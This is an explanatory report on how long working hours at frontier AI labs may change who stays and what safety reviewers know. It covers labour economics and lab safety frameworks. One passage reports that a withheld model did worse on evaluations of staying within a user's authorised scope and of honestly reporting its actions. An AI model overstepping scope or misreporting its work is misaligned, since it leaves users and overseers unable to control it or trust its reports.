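# How long working hours at AI labs affect who stays and what safety teams know

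## The claim, and what long hours, selection and safety capacity mean

Frontier AI labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They also test those models for dangerous abilities and decide, mostly on their own authority, when to release them. Many of their staff work very long weeks. PYMNTS's *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams*, which summarizes interviews by the Wall Street Journal, reports that some teams work around 100 hours a week. This raises the worry that long hours may change who works at a lab, and so how well the lab judges the danger of what it builds.

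"Long hours" here means a norm, written or unwritten, of working well beyond a standard week, roughly 60 hours or more. A single hard month before a launch does not count, because people decide whether to take or keep a job based on what they expect it to require year after year.

### The claim in four links

In full, the claim runs:

1. Long hours filter who joins a lab and who leaves it.
2. The filter removes cautious people, senior people and caregivers (staff who look after children or other dependants) more than it removes others.
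3. The people who remain accept more risk.
4. Departures erase knowledge that safety review needs.

Any of these can be false while the others are true. Hours might matter little compared with money and competition between employers. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) links the churn among elite researchers to extraordinary pay and the freedom to choose between companies with different cultures and missions. Hours might drive out parents and veterans who were no more cautious than anyone else. Risk tolerance means willingness to accept a chance of harm that one believes is real, so if the people who remain release a risky model because they think the danger is small, they may be mistaken about the facts, but they are not showing risk tolerance. And a lab that keeps good written records might lose many people but little knowledge.

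The part of the claim about lost knowledge and the part about caution also don't depend on each other, so evidence against one doesn't refute the other. A lab that loses ten veterans loses what they knew, whether they were bold or timid. And a lab could fill up with risk-tolerant people through hiring alone, without anyone leaving.

### Selection and treatment

Suppose that five of a lab's ten safety reviewers would hold back a model they had doubts about, but after a year of 80-hour weeks, only three of the ten would. Perhaps two cautious reviewers quit and the lab replaced them with bolder ones. This is a selection effect, because the group changed but no individual did. Or perhaps the same ten people are still there, but two are now too tired to argue for holding the model back. This is a treatment effect, because the hours changed the people. A survey of the team would give the same number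 in both cases, but the remedy would differ. A month's rest might restore the two tired reviewers, but it would not bring back anyone who had left.

Long hours do seem to impair the people who work them, at least according to testimony. In Interconnects' *Burning out*, a researcher who works on the Olmo language models writes that the ability to spot technical dead ends fades as burnout deepens. The claim about labs, though, concerns selection and turnover, so tiredness matters to it only when it makes people quit. Even then, long hours may not be the only cause. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes people who burned out of AI safety work although workload alone did not seem to explain it. In the post, a senior programme manager suggests that the moral stakes make it hard to switch off, even for people who do not work the longest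 hours.

Attrition, the share of staff who leave each year, changes the mix of a workforce when the rate is higher in one group than in another (differential attrition). If every group leaves at the same rate, the mix follows hiring. Suppose, using invented figures, that caregivers make up 30% of new hires at a lab of constant size, and that 20% of caregivers leave each year, compared with 10% of other staff. In the long run, the odds that a member of staff is a caregiver equal the odds among new hires multiplied by the other staff's leaving rate and divided by the caregivers' rate. That gives 30/70 × 10/20, or about 0.21, so caregivers make up 18% of staff. If the lab's reputation also cuts caregivers to 20% of new hires, their share settles at 11%.

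Growth weakens the effect of departures on the staff mix, because the yearly growth rate is added to both leaving rates in that ratio. In a lab that doubles every year, 10/20 becomes 110/120, and caregivers who make up 30% of hires settle at 28% of staff. At that growth rate, the mix depends far more on who joins than on who quits.

### Schneider's model of how organisations grow alike

The standard theory of this kind of sorting is attraction-selection-attrition, which the psychologist Benjamin Schneider set out in 1987. Jackson and Chung (2008), in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, describe it as a cycle. People are drawn to organisations whose members resemble them, organisations pick applicants who resemble their existing staff, and those who turn out not to fit leave. Over time the staff grow more alike in personality and interests. Schneider's "selection" means only the employer's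 choice among applicants, but a selection effect, in the wider sense used above, can arise at any of these stages. A long-hours norm could contribute at each stage by putting off applicants who want their evenings free, inclining interviewers towards those who don't mind working late, and wearing out people who misjudged the job.

Schneider had psychological traits in mind, which don't include being senior or having children. But in 1995 he and two colleagues wrote that they believed the predictions held equally well for demographic traits. Jackson and Chung agree that people sort one another by visible characteristics, but point out that these correlate only weakly with psychological ones. Older people tend to take fewer risks, according to a 1971 study that they cite, so a lab that loses its older staff probably loses some caution too. Because the correlation is weak, though, the loss is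 likely to be smaller than the number of departing parents and veterans would suggest.

The model also has less direct support than its fame suggests. *Do People Make the Place?*, an early test, studied people who had received job offers from two organisations and accepted one. If like attracts like, the people drawn to each organisation should have differed in their psychological needs. They differed in only one, the need for achievement, and the researchers called the support weak. Very long hours would probably select for something like a need for achievement, but that is not the same as a taste for risk. The test also covered only attraction, before anyone had started work.

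The research that Jackson and Chung review associates mixed workforces with better strategic decisions, but also with more conflict and higher turnover. A lab that grew more uniform might therefore have less conflict and keep its people longer, but make worse strategic decisions.

### What safety review consists of

Safety review is the testing, judgement and sign-off by which a lab decides whether it may train a model further, use it internally or release it. The review starts from a safety framework, a document in which the lab names dangerous abilities and sets thresholds, the levels of ability that require stronger precautions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, and another for models that could, among other things, replace the company's entire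 research staff at competitive cost. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has levels named High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

Staff then test what the model can do, how readily it helps someone with harmful aims, and how well its safeguards work. The lab publishes many of the results in a system card, a document that accompanies the release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, is more than 200 pages long. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. Outside specialists also rated how much it would help a weapons developer, on a scale from 0 to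 4. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0.

From this and much other evidence, Anthropic concluded "with some uncertainty" that the model may cross the threshold for helping people who have basic training but falls short of the one for replacing world-leading specialists. No formula turns such scores into a conclusion, so someone has to decide how much weight to give the chemist who disagreed.

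Executives make the release decision. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the test and safeguard reports, judges the remaining risk and recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. Every three to six months, Anthropic also produces a single Risk Report covering all its released models. Its experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate. If the argument for going ahead relies heavily on other companies' models posing similar risks anyway, the board and a separate trust must approve it too.

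The process can stop a launch. In September 2026, OpenAI withheld its model GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within the scope a user had authorised and one of reporting what it had done during a task.

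### Safety capacity and what reviewers need to know

A lab's safety capacity is its ability to do all this well. It depends on people, time, authority and knowledge, and a lab can be short of one while having plenty of the others. Anthropic's testing schedule is an example of how time can run short. The company at first required a full round of tests every three months, but found that this pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly and developing better methods. In 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months.

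Departures threaten knowledge more directly than they threaten the other parts of safety capacity. Institutional memory is what an organisation knows from its own past, and it is held partly in documents, tools and routines and partly in people's heads. Reviewers draw on at least four kinds of institutional memory.

The first version of Anthropic's policy had a threshold for a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own. In 2024 the company changed it to a checkpoint that only prompts further testing. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it studied the threats, and now believed that the original level did not warrant the stronger safeguards. A reviewer who knows that a threshold began as a placeholder will treat it differently from one who thinks it was a careful estimate. Anthropic has since reworded its threshold for automated research twice, in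 April and July 2026, and concedes that it has been hard to define. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects labs to alter a threshold when a model crosses it in some apparently harmless way. If so, it matters a great deal whether anyone involved in the decision remembers what the threshold was for.

Safety teams learn which tests have misled them before. Anthropic admitted that some evaluations in its first year under the policy lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Leaving these out can make a model look weaker than it is. In the 2026 system card, Anthropic says it will drop a test on evading the screening of DNA orders, because a good score may be weak evidence that the designs would work in a laboratory. Outsiders can have this kind of knowledge too. METR, an organisation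 that evaluates AI models, concluded that the February 2026 Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. One reason, given in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, was that METR's own earlier studies had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers from the kind of staff survey Anthropic had relied on.

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In February 2026 the company rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which now separates its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry that it says it cannot commit to following alone. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees saying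 in almost every conversation about the policy that it was an explicit commitment and that outsiders should hold the company to it. No changelog records assurances of that kind. Other assurances are written down, but in separate places. OpenAI (2026) keeps a second framework to show how its practices fit Californian and European law, and Anthropic maintains a public account of its commitments under several voluntary schemes.

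A reviewer who assumes that every safeguard works as described will misjudge the risk. Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Separately, thezvi reports that models under evaluation had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, which the company noticed only when it reviewed old tests. Neither lapse is evidence that knowledge was lost when staff left, since a fully staffed team with low turnover can also make such mistakes.

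Much of this knowledge survives in writing, and the examples above come largely from documents that the labs chose to publish. Anthropic also shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, so no single resignation removes what is in them. But a changelog gives only a decision and a sentence or two of reasons. It seldom records the options that people rejected or the test result that made them uneasy, and the claim about lost knowledge is most plausible for these unrecorded details.

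### Where the evidence comes from

Nobody has published data that follow a lab's staff over time and record their hours, attitudes to risk and reasons for leaving, so this report relies on four kinds of partial evidence.

Press interviews are the main source on hours. The people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal repeatedly said they chose their hours, PYMNTS reports, and many also said the pace had worn them down. But interviews with current staff miss people who have already left because of the hours, so they too have a selection effect.

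Career-profile data, which come from the job histories people post on professional networking sites, cover people who leave as well as those who stay. They can show how long people stay and where they go next. But they contain nothing about hours or caution, and they don't distinguish a move to a rival for better pay from a move to escape exhaustion.

Resignation statements give reasons for leaving, but only from people willing to speak in public, who are unlikely to be typical. Contracts can also limit what leavers say. Anthropic has committed not to impose non-disparagement terms that would discourage former employees from raising safety concerns, so their silence about safety is somewhat more informative than it would be at a company without such a rule.

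Research from other industries provides by far the richest evidence on hours, turnover and forgetting, including measurements that no lab has released. But its findings may not apply to AI labs, because few of the workers studied could earn as much as an AI researcher or join a rival firm the following week, and few believed that their work might decide whether a dangerous technology went well.

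## Working hours at AI labs and their use as a test of commitment

The best-known figure for working hours at AI labs, 80 to 100 a week, comes from *AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race* (2025), by Wall Street Journal reporters Olson and Bobrowsky. A 100-hour week means working more than fourteen hours every day, which would leave someone who slept eight hours a night with twelve hours a week for everything else.

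Few people seem to work 100-hour weeks. The article, which the blogger JL (2025) reposted at length in *AI Employees Put In 100 Hour Work Weeks As Pressure For Results*, applies the figure to top researchers and executives. The reporters place the most frantic work in a fairly small group, many of whom improve the core models or build new abilities into products. These teams often keep working after lower-paid colleagues have gone home. Axios' *Overwork is so back* (2025), which draws on the same article, describes the group as highly sought-after experts, some with seven-figure pay. PYMNTS therefore went further than the reporting when its headline called 100-hour weeks "the norm" for AI teams.

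Olson and Bobrowsky don't say how many people they interviewed, but they name three: Josh Batson, a research scientist at Anthropic, Madhavi Sewak, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Aparna Chennapragada, a product chief at Microsoft. None of the three says how many hours they work per week. Sewak comes closest, saying "Everyone is working all the time".

The article's only measured data come from Ramp, an expense-management company, which recorded a surge in Saturday orders on corporate cards from San Francisco-area restaurants between noon and midnight. The increase was far larger than in earlier years or in other American cities. This is decent evidence that more people in the area work on Saturdays. But Ramp's customers are companies of many kinds, and the orders don't show how long people worked. Someone who ordered takeaway at six in the evening could have started at nine or at four.

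### Seventy hours, ninety hours and the average

A BBC report of August 2026 gives a more precise figure, though it comes from one person. According to TechSpot's summary, a former technical employee of OpenAI, who left in 2025, worked at least 70 hours in most weeks there. The same person now works 50 to 60 hours a week at another AI start-up, except during sprints, the periods of intense work before a release. Someone who simply liked working would probably have worked as much in the new job, so at least part of the difference came from OpenAI or the team there.

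The BBC also heard that sprints at OpenAI and Anthropic could last for weeks and exceed 90 hours a week. TechSpot attributes this to "some employees" but doesn't say how many. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Is Said to Boost Work Efficiency* makes the weaker claim that sprints sometimes lasted several weeks and that some employees worked more than 90 hours in a seven-day period. The difference matters because a single 90-hour week is much easier to bear than several in a row. Neither company responded to the BBC's requests for comment.

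Calvin French-Owen has described such a sprint under his own name. He worked on OpenAI's technical staff from May 2024 to June 2025, according to Thubron's *Former OpenAI staffer reveals culture of secrecy, speed, and X obsession*. His team built and released Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, in seven weeks, working past 11 p.m. and at weekends, according to Particle News's summary of his account. His account fits the BBC's description of sprints, but it covers only one product and one team.

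The BBC's account of Meta relies on one current and one former employee, neither of whom gave a weekly total of hours. They described late nights, weekend work and feeling always on call. They also said that Meta had moved people onto AI teams with little warning, which staff called being "drafted". The former employee said that anyone who refused had to quit. Meta has since softened its approach, but only after reassigning many people.

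All these accounts may overstate the hours. The people the Journal named still worked at their companies, and people who stay in a punishing job have some reason to make it sound heroic. Nathan Lambert, the Olmo researcher who wrote the Interconnects essay on burnout, thinks plenty of the talk about hours on social media is "performative flexing", although he considers enough of it real. Three of the four people whose accounts the BBC reported in most detail had left the employer they described, and people who leave may remember the worst weeks most clearly.

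Reports of peak hours, even accurate ones, are poor evidence of how long people work in ordinary weeks. Someone who works 50 hours in a normal week and 90 hours a week during two four-week sprints a year averages about 57 hours over 48 working weeks, just under the roughly 60 hours that mark a long-hours norm. If a tenth of a lab's staff work 90 hours and everyone else works 50, the lab's average is 54. No lab has published its average hours, so it is quite possible that a long-hours norm exists in some teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind but not across any of those companies as a whole.

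An average could also hide the longest weeks, which may matter most to someone deciding whether to take a job. A parent who has to collect a child at six might manage 50 hours a week indefinitely but have to turn down a job that required 90 hours a week for eight weeks of the year.

### The hours of safety staff

The claim about safety review depends on the hours reviewers work, which are even less well documented. Batson is the closest to a safety researcher among those who have spoken about their workload. He told the Journal that he and his colleagues were trying to increase their understanding of models faster than the models were changing, and that he worked hard because of Anthropic's stated concern for building ethical AI. So worry about AI can make someone work longer. If many safety researchers feel as he does, long hours might drive out fewer cautious people than the claim assumes,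 at least until they wear out.

In 2024 the Washington Post reported, in a story republished by the Sun Journal, that OpenAI had squeezed its testing of GPT-4o into a single week. William Saunders, a research engineer who had left OpenAI that February, said he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a launch date. Jan Leike, an OpenAI executive who resigned days after the launch, wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

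A short deadline does not always lead to long hours, however. A team given one week for testing can work 90 hours, or it can work 45 hours and run fewer tests. Working 90 hours may eventually make people leave, while running fewer tests exhausts nobody but immediately makes the review worse. Saunders' description of rushed work fits either case, so it should not count as evidence that safety staff work extreme hours.

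### Why the hours are so long

Employers mostly explain the hours by competition. Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, reports in *The Pulse #142* (Orosz, 2025) that many people in the industry expect the first company to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) to gain a lead its rivals can never close. AGI is roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks. If that prediction is right, a few months' lead could be worth almost any amount of effort. Orosz doesn't believe it, but thinks it drives many founders. Competition with China is another common reason, according to Nolan (2025), who reports that some Silicon Valley AI startups are asking employees to adopt China's "996" schedule of 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week. Chinese authorities declared that schedule illegal in 2021.

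Lambert gives a more technical reason. When ChatGPT appeared, the later stages of training a leading model consisted of two or perhaps three well-separated steps. Now teams train many intermediate versions, merge some and feed others into further steps, and all this work has to come together in a few models a year. Someone has to keep track of how the pieces fit. A lab can't easily halve that person's week by hiring a second person, who would first have to learn everything the first one knows. This would explain why a small core of people works the longest hours, and it suggests that losing someone in that core would be unusually damaging.

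High pay makes long hours easier to accept. Orosz thinks most people would refuse to work 80 hours a week indefinitely for less than they could earn in a 40-hour job, but would agree to it for one to three years if they could leave with $10 million. The second offer depends on an end date, and Lambert doubts there will be one, since he doesn't expect researchers to reach AGI and then "pack it up and go home". People who expected to work long hours for only a few years may find that the hours continue indefinitely, although they will be richer by then.

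A researcher with several rival offers may well choose such hours freely, as the Journal's interviewees insisted. The Meta staff who had to change teams or resign had much less choice. The former OpenAI employee was somewhere in between. Nobody mentioned a required number of hours, but the employee described "super cut-throat" performance reviews and sudden dismissals. Even without a written rule, people who see colleagues lose their jobs after poor reviews, and see those who remain in the office on Sunday, will conclude that they need to work long hours to keep their own jobs.

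It is unclear whether long hours help companies succeed. Orosz points out that Cognition, a start-up that expects more than 80 hours a week, makes one of the least-mentioned AI tools in his 2025 survey of engineers. Icon, an advertising start-up whose founder wanted people to work all seven days, seemed to be turning into an ordinary advertising agency. These two struggling companies are a reason not to treat employers' confidence in long hours as evidence that the hours work. They don't prove that long hours fail, since both companies might have done worse with shorter ones.

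### Brin's sixty hours

Some employers openly use long hours to identify committed staff. According to KQED's *Hustle Culture is Back in Silicon Valley*, some make the 996 schedule compulsory or use it to filter applicants. Rilla, an AI start-up in New York, has told people not to apply unless they are excited about working about 70 hours a week in the office. Most of these employers are young companies that do little or none of the safety review that frontier labs carry out.

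The clearest example from inside a frontier lab is much milder. In February 2025, Google co-founder Sergey Brin sent a memo to hundreds of people at Google DeepMind. The Verge printed it in full in *Google's cofounder tells AI staff to stop 'building nanny products'*. Brin wrote that, in his experience, about 60 hours a week was "the sweet spot of productivity", and he recommended being in the office at least every weekday. He also complained that a small number of people did the bare minimum, and called them unproductive and potentially "highly demoralizing to everyone else".

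Brin offered no data for the 60-hour figure and set no penalty for working less. According to Ma (2025), in *Sergey Brin told Google's AI staff that working 60 hours a week is ideal*, his only formal position at the company was his board seat, and the memo did not change Google's official policy of at least three days a week in the office. Brin also cautioned that people who worked much more than 60 hours could burn out or lose creativity, and by that standard the researchers in the Journal's article were working too much.

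The memo's last point is still relevant to the claim about caution. Brin wrote that Google's products were "overrun with filters and punts of various kinds", meaning that they too often blocked or dodged users' requests. He wanted Google to trust its users. A cautious employee could have objected to both the hours and the weaker safeguards. If that employee had resigned the next month, the hours would have been only one possible reason, and perhaps not the main one. The same problem arises wherever managers want both longer hours and faster releases.

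### The offer to Windsurf's staff

Cognition came much closer to a real test of commitment. In July 2025 it bought Windsurf, a rival maker of AI coding tools. Three weeks later it offered buyouts worth nine months' salary to the roughly 200 employees it had acquired, Mascarenhas and Huang report in *Cognition Offers Buyouts to Newly Acquired Windsurf Staff*. It had cut 30 jobs the week before. Scott Wu, Cognition's chief executive, told the employees in an email, "We don't believe in work-life balance". They had until 10 August to decide, and those who stayed would have to work at least six days or 80 hours a week, according to Entrepreneur.

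Wu defended the offer as a matter of honesty. In a public post that Orosz quotes, he wrote that Cognition described its culture openly when hiring, that many of its staff lived where they worked, and that Windsurf's employees had not expected to join such a company. Jeff Wang, who ran Windsurf, also defended the offer, arguing in Axios' *Coding startup Windsurf aims to rise from its own ashes* (2025) that a small company needed this intensity to compete with Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and that nine months' pay was hardly bad treatment.

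The episode is unusually useful for studying selection because Windsurf's employees joined before Cognition acquired the company and set new terms. People who apply to Cognition itself have usually heard about the hours, so anyone who dislikes them may never apply. Comparing the Windsurf employees who stayed with those who left could therefore show whom an 80-hour week drives away from a workforce not already selected for accepting it.

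But the money would make the comparison less clear. An engineer who could find an equally good job within a month would gain about eight months' pay by leaving, while one who expected to search for a year would lose money. The offer therefore appealed both to people who disliked the hours and to people other companies were keen to hire, including some who would happily have worked 80 hours a week elsewhere. TBPN Digest's *Cognition integrates Windsurf acquisition with performance-first culture offer and accelerated equity* (2025) reports that those who left would also receive their full four-year share grants at once, which would remove another reason to stay. According to the same digest, Wu accepted that Cognition would lose strong people.

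The group was not representative of Windsurf's original staff, since Google had hired 40 people from the company. Without a breakdown of who took the buyout by age, family situation or attitude to risk, the episode is evidence of what an employer wanted to achieve, but not yet of who left because of the hours.

### Musk's ultimatum at Twitter

In November 2022, Elon Musk had similarly told the remaining employees of Twitter, now X, to commit to a new "extremely hardcore" culture or leave with severance pay, as Nolan recalls. People who worry about AI labs sometimes treat this as a precedent because Twitter, though it did not review frontier models, had trust-and-safety staff who dealt with abuse and other harmful content.

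Musk had already laid off a large part of Twitter's workforce before he issued the ultimatum. An employer chooses whom to lay off, possibly for reasons unrelated to hours, while employees decide for themselves whether to leave in response to an ultimatum. Comparing Twitter's trust-and-safety team before Musk arrived with the team after the deadline would combine both kinds of departure, along with any resignations in between. Only departures in response to the ultimatum could show how a demand for longer hours affects such a team.

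Even those departures would be hard to interpret. People might have left because they objected to the hours, to Musk, or to his plans for the platform, and others might have stayed because they welcomed the new culture or needed the salary or a work visa. Responses to Cognition's offer would be easier to interpret because the offer centred on a demand for 80 hours, whereas "hardcore" was vague.

### Time off

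Labs have done far more to make long hours bearable than to limit them. Olson and Bobrowsky report that some companies serve food at weekends, which helps people who are in the office anyway but may also keep them there. Some also appoint "captains", who watch a model's outputs closely for a short rotation or oversee the development of a product for several weeks. The reporters describe the short rotations as a way to make sure somebody is always available, though they could also protect people by passing the duty to someone else.

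The best-known rest measure is the week off that OpenAI gave its entire staff in July 2025 to "recharge". Gizmodo interpreted this as a move in the competition for talent, because Meta was recruiting OpenAI's researchers with very large offers at the time. Both explanations may be true, since a company that fears losing people has good reason to let them rest. But one week off barely lowers average hours over a year, since someone who works 70 hours in each of the other 51 weeks still averages almost 69 hours a week.

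In 2026 OpenAI urged other employers to try a four-day week without cutting pay, arguing that AI would soon speed up much of their work. The former employee who spoke to the BBC said OpenAI had not tried this itself during their time there. At Microsoft, Chennapragada tells people that AI should do the round-the-clock work for them.

There is little sign so far that AI tools shorten their users' working week. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, followed hundreds of employees at an American technology company for eight months. Those who used AI worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and carried on later into the day, partly because they had to check its output.

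## How required hours shape who joins and who is promoted

An employer that advertises a 70-hour week, as Rilla does, puts off some applicants who could do the job well. Economists have explained why a sensible employer might do this anyway, and why the hours can end up longer than even the keenest applicants would choose.

### The rat race

The basic idea comes from the economist George Akerlof, whose 1976 paper *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race* imagines assembly lines that run at different speeds. Employers can't see how able each worker is, so they pay everyone on a line according to the line's average output. Abler workers therefore want to keep less able ones off their line, so they choose one too fast for the others to bear. As a result, they work faster than they would if employers could see how able each worker was.

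*Rat Race Redux* (Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor, 1996) applied this idea to large law firms. These firms hire junior lawyers, called associates, and promote a few of them to partner after some years. The partners own the firm and share its income, so a partner who slacks off still collects a share of what the others earn. Partners therefore want to promote people with a lasting inclination to work hard. They can't observe that inclination directly, so they rely on how many hours an associate has billed to clients.

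Associates know this, so someone who would much rather work a short week has good reason to imitate the hard workers until they are promoted and then ease off. The firm can prevent this only by expecting so many hours that imitation isn't worthwhile.

An example with invented figures shows where the hours settle. Suppose that, at the firm's rate of pay, some associates would prefer to work 45 hours a week and others 60. Working x hours a week more than they prefer is as unpleasant to them as losing $100 × x² a year, so each extra hour is worse than the one before. The prospect of promotion is worth $40,000 to an associate for each year spent trying for it.

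If the firm promotes everyone who works 60 hours, the people who prefer 45 have to work 15 extra hours, at a cost of 100 × 15², or $22,500 a year. That is less than $40,000, so they do it, and the firm can't tell the two groups apart. At 65 hours their cost reaches 100 × 20², or $40,000, and they no longer gain by imitating the others. The firm therefore requires 65 hours, or slightly more. The people who prefer 60 accept this because the five extra hours cost them only $2,500, but they would be happier at 60 and work the extra hours only to distinguish themselves from the people who prefer 45.

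The firm has to require longer hours when promotion is worth more. It has to require 75 hours to deter imitators if promotion is worth $90,000 a year, and 100 hours if it is worth about $300,000.

No firm can easily cut its required hours alone. One that cut them to 60 a week would attract people who prefer 45 and are willing to hide it for a few years. This is adverse selection, in which an attractive offer draws the people the employer hoped to avoid. If every firm cut its hours at once, none would draw worse applicants than its rivals, but all would lose long hours as a signal and need another way to choose partners.

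In this model, long hours filter people only by how much of a burden those hours are at the time. Someone who will always want short weeks is filtered out in the same way as someone who has a baby this year and would gladly work 60 hours a week in five years. Long hours would filter out cautious people in particular only if cautious people happened to find them more of a burden, and nothing in the model implies that they do.

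### What lawyers say about their hours

To test their account, Landers and colleagues collected data from two large law firms and concluded that associates there worked inefficiently long hours. The sample is small, and it excludes anyone who refused the hours at the outset. That exclusion probably makes the finding stronger, since even people who had accepted the job were working too much.

Later surveys suggest the same, although they are cruder. *Associates in the Trenches* reports that, of 2,377 associates who answered at least part of an online ABA Journal survey, 84.2% would have accepted lower pay for a lower billable-hour requirement. Almost a third wanted to cut their hours by 20%. The magazine called its survey unscientific, and unhappy associates were presumably more likely to fill it in. WorkLife's *Gen Z lawyers grapple with work-life balance reality* (2024) reports another survey,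 of more than 500 Generation Z associates, in which over half said they would take a pay cut for fewer billable hours.

Many people in ordinary jobs would also like to swap some pay for time, so these answers don't prove that a rat race exists. Still, few firms offer the swap, even though many of their staff say they want it. Adverse selection is one plausible explanation, because the first associate to ask for shorter hours reveals something that partners would hold against them.

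Law firm partners seem more content with their hours than associates do. Bloomberg Law's *Partners, Associates Have Totally Different Views on Long Hours* describes a survey of more than 1,700 partners, most of whom appeared to think the time they put in was worth it. Billing more hours did not by itself significantly increase a partner's earnings. Bringing in clients and charging higher rates mattered more. If extra hours bring a partner little extra money, a firm has more reason to promote people who will work hard without being paid for it. If firms do promote such people, that would help explain why partners mind the hours less.

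Long hours early in a career may also have a more useful purpose. In *Allocating Effort and Talent in Professional Labor Markets*, Barlevy and Neal note that many professional firms combine heavy workloads with "up or out" rules, under which people who miss promotion have to leave. They argue that this combination helps a firm learn sooner which recruits would make good partners, because an associate who handles twice as many cases gives the firm twice as much to judge by. If so, the hours select for talent rather than a liking for long weeks, but talented people who can't work those hours never get the chance to show their ability.

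### Jobs in which longer hours earn more per hour

Employers may also want long hours because, in some jobs, an hour from someone who is always there is worth more than an hour from someone who isn't. This explanation, which doesn't depend on hidden traits or imitation, comes from the economist Claudia Goldin's lecture to the American Economic Association, *A Grand Gender Convergence* (Goldin, 2014). She argues that the value of always being there depends crucially on whether one worker can take over from another. A lawyer who knows a client's affairs can't pass all that knowledge to a colleague at five o'clock, so the firm loses something whenever that lawyer goes home.

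In Goldin's model, someone who works a fraction λ of full time produces λ × k, where k is output per unit of time, as long as λ is above a minimum. Below that minimum, they produce λ × k × (1 − δ), where δ is the share of output lost because they are away too much.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a job yields $100 an hour, the minimum is 50 hours a week and δ is 0.3. Someone who works 60 hours produces $6,000 a week, but someone who works 40 produces $2,800 instead of $4,000. Another job, where people can easily replace one another, yields a flat $80 an hour. A person who wants to work 40 hours will move there, because they would earn $3,200, while one who wants to work 60 will stay. The two jobs end up with people who want different hours, even though neither employer tried to select for that.

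Lawyers' pay fits this pattern. Goldin used surveys of University of Michigan law school graduates from 1982 to 1991. Five years after graduation, lawyers who worked 10% longer earned roughly 7% more. Fifteen years after graduation, they earned about 14% more, or 12% after allowing for time out of work, part-time years and time in the current job. By then, women made up 29% of the group, 18% of those who worked 55 hours or more a week, and 83% of those who worked fewer than 35.

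These figures also fit the rat-race model. Many of the people working the longest hours fifteen years after law school were promoted because they worked long hours, so their high hourly pay could be the reward for winning that competition. Goldin's explanation and Akerlof's can both be true of the same firm, and data on pay alone can't distinguish between them.

Professions can change how they reward long hours, as pharmacy has. Pharmacists' pay rises almost in proportion to their hours, so part-time pharmacists earn about as much per hour as full-time ones. Goldin attributes this to shared computer records and standardised drugs, which let one pharmacist take over from another without any loss of quality (*Harvard economist Claudia Goldin examines the gender wage gap*, Harvard Magazine).

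### Whether safety reviewers can stand in for each other

On Goldin's evidence, technology jobs look more like pharmacy than like law. In American data from 2009 to 2011, actuary was the only technology or science occupation studied in which annual pay rose more than proportionally with weekly hours. Goldin also compared occupations on five traits, using descriptions from the US Department of Labor. Scores are in standard deviations from the average, and a higher score on any trait suggests that workers have less control over when they work or that colleagues can less easily fill in for them.

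| Trait | Technology and science | Business | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict deadlines | −0.49 | 0.26 | 1.51 |
| Contact with others | −0.84 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| Keeping up working relationships | −0.61 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Structured versus unstructured work | −0.52 | 0.31 | 1.22 |
| Freedom to make decisions | −0.46 | −0.01 | 0.76 |

These data are older than today's frontier labs, and an average over all engineers and scientists may be a poor guide to the small teams who train the largest models. Lambert writes that someone on those teams has to keep track of many interlocking training steps, which sounds much more like a lawyer's work for a complicated client.

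Nobody seems to have scored safety reviewers on the five traits, but a rough attempt is possible. Running tests resembles pharmacy, because a fixed set of virology questions should give much the same result whoever runs it, and a second tester can continue from the first one's records. Deciding what the results mean is closer to law. Reviewers work towards launch dates, need the cooperation of the people who built the model, and have to use a lot of discretion, such as when two chemists rate a model as highly as an expert and a third gives it zero. A reviewer who has followed that disagreement for a month can't quickly hand it over to someone else.

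A lab therefore has some control over how easily its reviewers can replace one another. If it standardises its tests and records the reasons for its judgements, two people working 40 hours each can do the work of one person working 80, and also provide a second opinion. Otherwise it will depend on a few people who are always available, and losing any of them will disrupt its work badly. Labs that rotate their "captains" already divide at least some demanding work.

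### The 80-hour cap on American medical residents

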